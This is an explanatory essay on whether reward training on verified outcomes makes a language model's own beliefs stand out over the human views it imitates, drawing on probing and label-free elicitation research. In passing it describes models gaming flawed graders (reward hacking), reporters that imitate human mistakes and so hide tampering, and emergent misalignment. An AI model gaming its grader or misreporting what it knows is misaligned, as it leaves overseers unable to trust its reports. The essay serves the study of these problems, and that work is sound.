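# Does reinforcement learning on real outcomes make a language model's own beliefs more salient than the human views it imitates?

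## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text, almost all of it written by humans. To predict a textbook or a forum argument correctly, the network has to represent what the author believes. A capable enough network may also form its own estimate of what is true, which can differ from the author's view. The *imitated human view* is the model's internal estimate of what people, or one particular author, would say about a claim. The model's *own belief* is its best internal estimate of whether the claim is true, regardless of what people think. Developers then train the model with rewards. Some rewards come from human raters, and others come from checks against the world, such as a proof checker or a forecast question that has since been resolved. Checks against the world might make the model's own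 belief stand out more inside the network, and human ratings might do the same for the imitated human view. A method for reading "truth" from the network will return whichever of the two stands out more.

### A claim that experts had wrong

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so this is only slightly faster than linear growth, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026) that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. One of them, Timothy Gowers, admits that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

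The conjecture is false. In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI produced a construction with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit pairs for infinitely many $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) credits the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin with showing that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

Suppose a language model whose training text stops in April 2026 is given the sentence "Erdős's unit distance conjecture is true." If its task is to predict a combinatorialist's reply, the right prediction is "probably, yes". Suppose the model then works out the counterexample in a long computation. Its estimate that the conjecture is true should fall to nearly zero, but its prediction about combinatorialists should not change, because they have not seen the proof. The network can use the prediction to continue a survey article from 2025 and the estimate to choose which line of proof to pursue.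 It could well represent the two as separate features in its *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

The OpenAI episode does not establish that this happened. OpenAI published a proof, an abridged chain of thought (the model's written working) and some success rates, none of which measures the model's activations. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician in Alon and colleagues, attributes such successes to wide technical knowledge and patience with approaches that people dismiss. Neither requires the model to have doubted the conjecture before it started.

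A model's own belief and the human view it imitates agree on most claims, which makes them hard to tell apart. If the model's own belief is right on all of a thousand claims and the imitated view is wrong on thirty, a classifier that reads only the imitated view scores 97%, and few experimenters would suspect anything. If the answer key comes from people who share those thirty errors, that classifier scores 100%, and one that reads the model's own belief scores 97%. Useful test claims are therefore scarce, because the consensus has to be wrong and the tester has to know it. They also stop being useful once the consensus is corrected. Mathematicians now write that the unit distance conjecture is false, so the two signals would agree again in a model trained on this year's text.

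*Salience* means how strongly a feature shows in a model's activations and how easily a method can find it without labels. It becomes important once models know things that people do not, because nobody can then supply the correct answers. The natural tool in that case is a *label-free method*, which finds a true/false labelling inside a model without being given any correct labels. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that such methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent, even the opinion of a character in the prompt. If the most prominent feature is the human view the model imitates, the method returns the human consensus, and its user may mistake that for the model's independent judgement.

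### Where the distinction comes from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a predictor, a network that forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the camera, so the forecast video shows a safe diamond after a thief has taken it. To get that video right, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The designers therefore add a second output, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using only cases that people can easily label with confidence.

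Two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms and answers from that. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the list of actions, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, so they have the same training loss and the data doesn't favour the honest one. In the tampered-camera case, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Labelling errors favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the labeller's mistakes while the direct translator is penalised for being right.

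A direct translator reads out the model's own belief, and a human simulator reads out the imitated human view. These terms don't fit language models exactly. The vault's predictor models cameras, so the reporter would have to build much of its simulation of a person itself, whereas a language model learns to predict what people say throughout its first stage of training. The imitated human view therefore presumably starts with an advantage, which later training can reduce or increase.

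*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, warned that language models trained by imitation may reproduce human errors, and that training them for high ratings may leave errors that raters cannot detect. It proposed looking for truth in the models' activations instead. Collin Burns, the first author, then asked in 2022 whether a strong model would represent human beliefs and its own separately. He guessed that the models of the day had roughly one truth-like feature, which represented what a human would say is true, and that a superhuman model would also have one for what the model itself believes. He expected so few truth-like features that a few bits of information would be enough to identify the right one.

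Burns also suggested a way to supply those bits. On questions beyond human knowledge, the feature for the imitated human view should be near fifty-fifty, while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident one way or the other. That test may work where people have no opinion. But experts leaned firmly the wrong way on the unit distance conjecture, so both features would be confident and the test could not distinguish them. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues similarly warn that newer label-free techniques may fail where consistent, salient human beliefs are wrong.

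*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) named the worry "imitation saliency". Its experiments fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The paper notes that future models will probably represent human behaviour prominently, so they may copy a human supervisor, mistakes included, more easily than the strong models in the experiments copied a weak one. It also raises the possibility that superhuman knowledge will come from reinforcement learning and not from imitation. It lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its open problems.

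### Three training signals

In *next-token prediction*, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower that loss over trillions of tokens. Truth affects the loss only indirectly, through its influence on what people write. If the next sentence in a 2020 survey calls the conjecture plausible, the loss falls when the network predicts "plausible".

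In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude from this that a language model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. They argue that a belief is defective when it is false, while an internal state that serves text prediction is defective only when it predicts text badly. Even an accurate internal model of the world would therefore not be made of beliefs, and a simpler, false one might predict text better. On their account, later training that rewards truthfulness can turn such states into beliefs. The definition of own belief given above is weaker. It requires only an estimate of truth that can differ from the prediction of what people say, and a language model trained on text alone might have one.

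*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually comes after the text stage:

1. The model writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. People rate the answers or say which of two they prefer.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements.
4. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

Raters reward truthfulness, which is why Hofweber and colleagues offer RLHF as one way a model could come to have beliefs. More precisely, raters reward answers they think are truthful. In 2025, for example, a well-informed rater would probably have marked down an answer that flatly said the unit distance conjecture is false.

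*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* bases the reward on a verifiable result instead of a rater's judgment. For example, a program can compare the model's final number with the solution, a test suite can run its code, or its forecast can be checked once the outcome is known. The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward, whether a program, a person or another model.

The reinforcing step can be the same with either kind of grader. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model samples several answers to one prompt, the grader scores them, and the update makes answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. If two of eight answers score 1 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25, so the update makes the two more likely and the six less likely. If all eight score the same, the update reinforces none of them.

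### Reading a feature from the activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to read off some property. The usual kind is linear. It computes

$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot\phi(x)+b),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer after the model has read statement $x$, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With labels "true" and "false" on a few thousand statements, standard logistic regression finds $w$ and $b$. The list $w$ then defines a *truth direction*: moving along it in activation space takes one from statements that the probe scores as false to statements it scores as true.

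A researcher can train a second probe on the same activations, with labels for whether most people would call each statement true. The two probes can differ only if the training data includes statements that most people get wrong, because otherwise the two sets of labels are identical.

The *AUROC* of a probe is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the probe orders five of the six true-false pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because only the order of the scores matters, a probe can have a high AUROC and still give every statement a score above one half. An AUROC of 0.95 on ordinary facts is also what a probe of the imitated human view would get.

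### Four meanings of "more salient"

Researchers who ask whether training made a feature "more salient" may be measuring any of four things, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

| Sense | What the experimenter does | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Trains a probe with labels and checks whether it reads the feature more accurately | Whether the network makes any use of the feature |
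| Prominent | Runs a label-free method and sees which feature it finds first | Whether a less prominent feature is there as well |
| Causal | Changes the feature in the activations and watches the output | Whether the feature drives the output without the intervention |
| Stated | Reads the model's answers | What the activations contain |

Farquhar and colleagues give a clear example of a feature that is readable but not prominent. They measured how close label-free methods come to the performance of a probe trained with labels, using a probe with random weights as the floor. When they added a character's verdict to each film review, the activations still separated positive from negative reviews, but the label-free methods sorted the reviews by the character's verdict.

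A truth direction can be readable without being causal, because a labelled probe finds anything that correlates with its labels, including information that later layers ignore. The usual test for causality is to add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model processes a claim, and see whether the answer flips. A large enough push in almost any direction disturbs the output, so the effect should be compared with that of adding a random vector of the same size.

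A model's answers are the weakest guide to its internals, but they are all that a reward on answers scores. If outcome-based training makes a model contradict popular errors more often, its estimate of the truth may have improved, or the estimate may have been there all along and training only changed which signal reaches the output. The reverse can happen under RLHF, where a model may learn to repeat what raters think while a probe of its activations still finds a different answer. OpenAI's disproof is evidence only about what the model states.

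"More" also requires comparing the model's own belief with the imitated human view, both before and after training. Suppose that training raises the AUROC of a probe for the model's own belief from 0.80 to 0.85, and that of a probe for the human view from 0.85 to 0.95. The model's own belief has become more readable, but it is now further behind the human view. An experiment that measures only one of the two, or measures them only after training, would miss this. Reusing the old probe after training can also mislead, because training may have rotated the truth direction without weakening it. Checking whether the feature moved or weakened requires fitting a new probe to the new activations.

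## Which answer each kind of reward pays for

Suppose human consensus is right on 90 of 100 true-or-false claims. One answerer, the repeater, always gives the consensus answer, and another, the truth-teller, always gives the true answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that what people write always follows the consensus, and that raters approve an answer exactly when it agrees with the consensus.

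When answers are scored against human text or rater approval, the repeater scores 100 out of 100 and the truth-teller scores 90. A perfect checker gives the truth-teller 100 and the repeater 90. The scores differ only because of the ten claims that people have wrong. Both give the same answers on the other 90, so grading the answers can't distinguish them there.

A model in training usually gives a mixture of the two kinds of answer. Suppose the consensus wrongly holds that one of the ten claims is true, and the model, sampled eight times, answers "true" six times and "false" twice. If a perfect checker assigns the rewards, GRPO makes the "false" answers more likely. Raters who share the consensus would reward the "true" answers instead, and GRPO would make the model more likely to repeat the popular error.

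If the checker can mark only the 90 claims on which the consensus is right, both answerers get full marks, so the reward doesn't favor resembling either one. Training may still reduce careless slips, but it leaves the model as inclined to follow the consensus as it was after text prediction. This case is realistic because people who write training problems choose ones whose answers they are sure of, and other experts mostly share those answers. The designers of the vault reporter in Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment had the same problem, since they could label only the easy cases.

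The truth-teller's lead equals the number of popular errors that the checker covers. If the checker marks 40 claims and four of them are popular errors, the lead is four. Some checkable questions can expose popular errors even if nobody knows the answer beforehand. *ReSyn* (2026) pairs each training question with a verifier that judges the model's solutions and returns 1 or 0. The outcome of a forecast question can also contradict the consensus.

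### When the model's own belief can be wrong

No model is a truth-teller. It has an estimate of what is true, and that estimate may be worse than the consensus. Suppose the model's own belief disagrees with the consensus on 20 claims and is right on each of those with probability $q$. Because each claim is either true or false, exactly one side is right wherever they disagree. Following the belief gets $20q$ of the 20 right on average, and following the consensus gets $20(1-q)$. Under a perfect checker the belief therefore leads by

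$$20q-20(1-q)=20(2q-1).$$

At $q=0.4$ the lead is −4. On the 100 claims above, this happens if the model rejects eight of the ten popular errors but also rejects 12 claims that people have right. If it always follows its own belief, it gets 86 claims right, against 90 for the consensus. Outcome-based training would therefore teach this model to defer to people, even though it recognizes most of their mistakes.

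At $q=0.7$ the lead is +8, but only in a field where people are wrong more often. The model has to be right on 14 disputed claims, and in the original example the consensus is wrong on only ten. If the consensus is instead right on 80 of 100 claims, a model that disputes 20 and is right on 14 of them gets 88. The more accurate the consensus, the fewer claims a model can dispute and still beat it. Where the consensus is wrong on ten claims, a model that disputes 20 can at best tie, by catching all ten errors.

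Rater approval does not depend on $q$. Following the model's own belief loses 20 approvals out of 100 whether $q$ is 0.4 or 0.7, so raters who share the consensus discourage the model just as much when it is more accurate than they are as when it is less accurate. Outcome reward favours the model's belief over the consensus only when $q$ is above one half, meaning the model is right more often than the consensus on the claims where they differ.

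The model can also treat some of the 20 disagreements differently from others. Suppose it can settle five of them by calculation and gets all five right, while on the other 15 it has only a hunch and gets three right. Overall $q$ is still 0.4. If it follows the calculation on the five and the consensus on the 15, it gets 17 of the 20 right, and 95 of the original 100. That beats always following the consensus (90) or its own belief (86), so this policy earns the most reward from a perfect checker.

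This complicates the idea of a model's own belief, which is defined as its *best* estimate. If a model accurately estimates that its hunches are less reliable than the consensus, it should count the consensus as evidence, so its best estimate on those 15 claims would already agree with people. On that reading, a model whose belief has $q$ below one half misjudges its own reliability, and outcome reward should correct this. Outcome reward can therefore also lead the model to use the imitated human view as evidence about the truth, so training against a checker might strengthen both features.

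### When the checker is wrong

Papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models against automatic checkers, tend to treat the checker as a stand-in for the truth. *ReLaX* (2025) calls the checker's signal objective and says it avoids the subjective biases and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) that come with preference-based rewards. A program is objective in that it applies the same rule to everyone's answers, but the rule can still be faulty.

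Suppose the checker is wrong on four of the 100 claims because it returns "false" whenever a calculation runs past its time limit. The truth-teller now scores 96, while an answerer who predicts the checker's verdict scores 100. Training could therefore strengthen the model's own belief, the human view it imitates, or its prediction of the grader's verdict. That prediction need not involve any opinion about the claim, since it can rest on a fact about the software.

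Predicting the grader's verdicts scores better than answering truthfully only if the model can predict the grader's errors. If the grader instead reverses four of 100 verdicts at random, no model can expect to score more than 96, and answering truthfully remains the best policy. Time limits, missing test cases and badly written answer keys cause predictable errors because the same flaws recur across questions. The reward may also depend on something unrelated to truth: *ReSyn* notes that training sometimes adds a reward for an answer's format, which a correctly formatted false answer could also earn.

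The repeater's score depends on where the checker's errors lie. If all four are on claims that people get right, the repeater loses points on those four as well as on the ten popular errors. If whoever wrote the answer key shared four of the popular errors, the repeater gains four points.

| Grader | Repeater | Truth-teller | Predictor of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, or raters who share the consensus | 100 | 90 | 100 |
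| Perfect checker on all 100 claims | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect checker on the 90 claims people have right | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Checker with four errors, all on claims people have right | 86 | 96 | 100 |
| Checker whose key contains four of the ten popular errors | 94 | 96 | 100 |

If the answer key contains five popular errors, the repeater and the truth-teller both score 95, and if it contains more than five, the repeater scores higher. A program that checks answers against such a key rewards the imitated human view much as a panel of raters would.

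The predictor of the grader never scores below the others in this table, but when the checker has four errors, it beats the truth-teller by only four points, all from the claims the checker gets wrong. A model that rarely sees such claims, or sees them when nothing in the question distinguishes them, may never learn where the checker's answers differ from the truth. Experiments on gameable graders, described below, show when models do learn this.

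### The argument that grounded rewards favour the model's own belief

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), the best-known case for learning from the world, contrasts "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, with human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates the action before its consequences are known. For example, rating a cake recipe by reading it is prejudgement, while eating the cake and reporting whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually limits performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters underrate. In the 100 claims, that limit is 90 correct answers.

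They extend the point to training that matches expert answers. They write that an agent trained on human thought and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on those from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each of these explanations by making hypotheses, running experiments and updating their principles. Without such contact with the world, an agent becomes what they call "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

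Their division between grounded and prejudged rewards does not match the division between programs and people. A person reporting the effect of an action counts as grounded, while a program that compares answers with an expert's key rewards the expert's mistakes. Some rewards that they count as grounded would favour the human view. Their list of signals from the environment includes likes, visits and sales. If an agent posts answers to the 100 claims and is rewarded for likes, the reward measures a real consequence, but that consequence is approval. If readers share the consensus, the agent gets the most likes by repeating it. A reward favours the model's own belief only if it depends on whether the claim is true.

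The essay is also about what agents can achieve, and contains little about how they represent truth. Its argument supports greater salience only if three more things are true. First, the model must contain an estimate of the truth that differs from the human view on some checked claims. Second, the updates must act on that estimate rather than on some other route to the right answer. Third, the estimate must become more prominent in the activations in general, including on claims that the checker never marks. Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards establishes none of these, though it makes the first more plausible for a model that has learned a great deal by experiment.

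A philosophical argument by Hofweber and colleagues bears on the second step. They suggest ways besides human feedback to make truth the standard for a model's internal states, which would turn those states into beliefs. Designers can connect a model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or train it on text chosen because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because on their account, whether a state is a belief depends on what it is supposed to do. By the same reasoning, a checker built to reward correct answers could turn internal states into beliefs.

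They raise a difficulty with this themselves. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and a camera may similarly tie a model only to what the camera shows. If a checker marks only the 90 of the 100 claims that people have right, training selects equally for states that track the truth and states that track the consensus. The designers may intend the states to be truthful, and on Hofweber and colleagues' account that intention could matter to whether the states count as beliefs. But the weights receive the same updates whatever the designers intend. The philosophical argument can therefore show that a state counts as a belief without showing that it stands out in the activations.

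### Reasons the shift might not happen

The reward acts only on answers the model produces, so if all eight sampled answers repeat a popular error, the update changes nothing. If a model gives the true answer to a contested claim 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight will contain no true answer.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of what this training changes inside reasoning models, cites work by Morris and colleagues suggesting that the training activates or rearranges existing abilities more than it adds new knowledge. A stronger hypothesis is that it only reweights the model's existing lines of reasoning and makes them less varied. Models trained this way often do worse than their starting versions on Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $K$ sampled answers is right.

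Pass@K is a weak measure for true/false claims, because someone who flips a coin for each answer has a 255 in 256 chance of getting at least one of eight answers right and so passing Pass@8. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) criticises Pass@K for crediting right answers that probably came from faulty or incomplete reasoning. The paper proposes a measure that also requires correct reasoning, and reports that by this measure training can promote correct reasoning at every value of $K$. If so, training could raise $q$. A model that starts with $q=0.4$ does best to defer, but better reasoning could raise its $q$ above one half, and it would then do better by trusting itself. In the meantime it would have to keep producing answers that go against the consensus, or the checker would have none to reward.

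Reweighting can also build on itself, since each round samples from the probabilities the previous round produced. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a program that writes proofs in a formal language. It started with around 100,000 human-written proofs, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

Even if outcome rewards only reweight what a model already represents, that is mainly evidence against the idea that they create a new belief. A model that represents both its own estimate and the human view could learn through reweighting alone to answer from its own estimate, though a label-free method might still find the human view first.

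The other doubt, about claims outside the checked fields, comes from a comment on *What would a human pretending to be an AI say*, a LessWrong post arguing that a model's reports of its inner experience are largely meaningless. The post argues that every description of an AI's inner life in the training text comes, directly or indirectly, from a person imagining one, so a model asked about its experience predicts what that person would write. The commenter disagrees with describing modern chatbots only as predictors, since later training rewards them for useful and correct answers. But the commenter also expects models to fall back on what they learned from human text as questions get further from their training, and expects their reasoning to work best in verifiable domains "because thats where they've gotten the most exercise". The commenter offers no measurements to support this guess.

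The 100 claims show why a checker could not prevent this. Suppose it marks 40 claims, including four popular errors, and never marks the other 60, which include six more. A truth-teller scores 40 out of 40, and so does a model that works out the answer in the checked fields and repeats the consensus everywhere else. They get the same reward, although the truth-teller is right on all 100 claims and the other model on only 94.

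Another participant in the discussion gives a reason to expect the opposite. They argue that training a model to code against a checker selects for effective behaviour rather than human-like behaviour, so the new habits it picks up probably emerged because they worked. Habits such as checking a claim by calculation, or distrusting a conclusion that doesn't fit the evidence, could carry over into fields where nobody checks the answers. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton on the Alignment Forum, points out that the two have in mind future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part than in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. If carry-over grows with the amount of such training, experiments on lightly trained models will understate it.

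Developers can also train one model with both kinds of reward, which strengthens the incentive to use the fallback. Suppose raters who share the consensus mark the 60 claims that the checker doesn't cover. A model that answers truthfully on the checked claims and repeats the consensus on the rest now scores 100. The repeater scores 96 because it repeats the four popular errors in the checked fields. The truth-teller scores lowest, at 94, because it contradicts the raters on the six errors they share.

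## Before any reward training: personas and planted opinions

Whether a reward moves a model towards its own belief or the human view depends partly on how strongly the model represents each beforehand. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some apply a truth probe while a model speaks as a character who held false beliefs. Others plant an opinion in the input and test whether a label-free method finds the opinion or the truth.

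### Truth probes during role-play

A language model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 should say that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves, because Darwin's contemporaries believed it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used claims like this to test whether role-play changes a model's internal truth signal or only its output. They chose ten historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a difference in their probe scores reflects the character's view or something correlated with it.

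The main models were Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct and Qwen 3 8B-Instruct. "Instruct" marks versions that developers trained further after text prediction, and this later stage may have included rewards for answers. The study is therefore not a strict baseline. None of its own interventions rewards a correct answer, though, so it does show what happens when a model's output departs from the truth for other reasons. There were five interventions:

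- A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) described the character's identity, era and knowledge.
- In-context examples gave up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the first person, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training taught the model to prefer in-character answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.
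- Emergent misalignment involved no historical character. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics too.

Llama identified itself as the character in every check with the system prompt, in 98% of checks after persona fine-tuning, and in about half of them with 32 in-context examples.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained the truth probe on 800 true and 800 false factual statements. They rescaled its output so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, and fitted a new probe to each model whose weights had changed. Persona fine-tuning raised Llama's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements from the same period scored 0.86. Qwen's score rose by 0.04.

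The model's behaviour under challenge agreed with the probe. The experimenters had the fine-tuned Llama assert one of the character's false beliefs and then replied that many experts disagreed. It stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims. The system prompt and the in-context examples also had only a small effect on the truth signal. They lowered the probe scores of every kind of statement, but those of the character's beliefs fell least. Part of this difference came from biographical text in general, since on Llama facts about other characters produced a gap about three-quarters as large.

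Emergent misalignment moved the signal further. On Llama, the signal rose by 0.28 for false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, although the training examples did not concern history. It rose by 0.12 to 0.16 for conspiracy theories, pseudoscience about race and sex, and claims in favour of AI domination. It rose by only 0.01 for false statements about ordinary facts, so the training did not blur true and false in general. The shift was also smaller on Qwen 3, where the signal for the historical claims rose by 0.15.

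The misaligned Llama defended 56% of 390 false claims when challenged. It often defended false claims about ordinary facts too, even though the probe scores for those claims had hardly moved. A model's refusal to back down is therefore weak evidence about its truth signal.

Open Character Training fell in between. It raised the character's false beliefs relative to the matched falsehoods by 0.20 on Llama and 0.09 on Qwen. The trained Llama model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original. This was the only persona method with a preference-training step, so it is the closest in the study to training on ratings, with a written description of the character in place of the raters. The experiment did not test that step separately, so the later training on self-descriptions may have caused the shift.

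Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe to tell the characters' false beliefs from the matched falsehoods. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Llama's activations therefore contain information about which falsehoods a past author would have endorsed, separate from information about which statements are true. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from wording, because different prompts generated the two sets of statements.

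A larger limitation is that the study separates one author's view from the modern view, but not the modern view from the model's own belief. Every statement the study counts as true is also one that educated people now accept. When Llama plays Darwin and its truth signal doesn't change, the signal could therefore be either the model's own belief or its picture of modern opinion.

### Contrast-consistent search

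Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that Burns and colleagues introduced, relies on the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. It works in three steps:

1. Write each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. From each "Yes" version subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
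3. Train a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises a probe that gives neither version a low probability. If $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. If both are 0.5, it is $0+0.25=0.25$.

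Across ten datasets the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels. It could also find the right answer when a model's output was wrong. When Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method's loss does not determine which end of its probe's scale means "true", so they used whichever labelling scored better.

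Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy this loss. Let $h$ be 1 if most people would answer "yes" to a question and 0 if they would answer "no". A probe that sets $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ makes both terms zero. So does a probe that follows the model's own belief, even on questions where that belief differs from the majority answer. Because both probes have the same loss, the result depends on which feature the probe's training reaches more easily.

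Farquhar and colleagues showed how arbitrary that feature can be. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each film review. The label-free methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many runs of contrast-consistent search sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a label-free method that searches for a good set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Internal coherence maximization gives a labelled dataset $D$ the score

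$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})-I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, meaning how confidently the model can infer the label $y_i$ of each example $x_i$ from the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

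The search starts from a few examples with random labels. At each step it picks another example, gives it the label the model rates most likely based on the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it correct poor early labels. The finished labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as training data for the same model.

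These experiments did start from models with no post-training. Wen and colleagues compared the method with contrast-consistent search and with training on labels from outside the model:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to questions that invite popular errors (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
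| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

In the last task, five human annotators averaged only 60% on the test pairs, so the method drew out an ability beyond theirs. On the pairs they labelled as training examples, they scored 53.8%, close to guessing. The model therefore probably had no strong human view of each pair to imitate instead of the truth. This is the favourable case Burns described in 2022.

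The method works only if the target concept is already prominent. When Wen and colleagues arbitrarily defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

TruthfulQA tests popular errors more directly, because its wrong answers include common misconceptions. The model's score of 90.9% suggests that its labels followed the truth. But Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the consistency rule for this dataset uses the correct labels, since it requires the model to give the same label to all answers to a question that have the same correct label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government, and the false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that recognises one of these as false must mark them all false, even if it would have been unsure about the others. TruthfulQA's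 misconceptions are also well documented, so text that corrects them is probably common in the training data.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce two of the other results, although Wen's team confirmed that the settings matched their own. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%.

They also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap in performance between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. If a model scored 50% without examples and 70% with correct ones, random labels would bring it to between about 61% and 69%. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what the task was. Reusing the model's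 own predictions as examples, and removing contradictions among them, recovered 83–100%.

These benchmarks are therefore a weak test of whether a method prefers truth to a competing signal. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets contain no widespread feature more salient than the correct label. For this reason, they warn about salient false human beliefs, which a model can predict from one another as easily as it can true claims.

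A label-free method can readily return human moral views. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied internal coherence maximization to four models that had not been post-trained. The resulting labels matched crowdsourced moral judgements at least 81% of the time on one benchmark. This agreement counted as success because people's judgements were the answer key, but the same tendency would produce an error on a factual claim that people have wrong.

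### A professor's answer and a politician's party

Some of the same researchers then built datasets in which another feature competes with the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used them to test methods on Llama 3.1 8B without post-training. The methods included contrast-consistent search, prompts that reuse the model's own predictions, and taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most. The researchers also tested a probe trained with correct labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would carry over to harder claims.

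In the first test, each arithmetic problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to say which was better. The prompt also gave a professor's answer, which agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and changing the grammatical tense lowered accuracy by no more than two points for most methods. A person's stated opinion therefore interfered more than a superficial change to the text.

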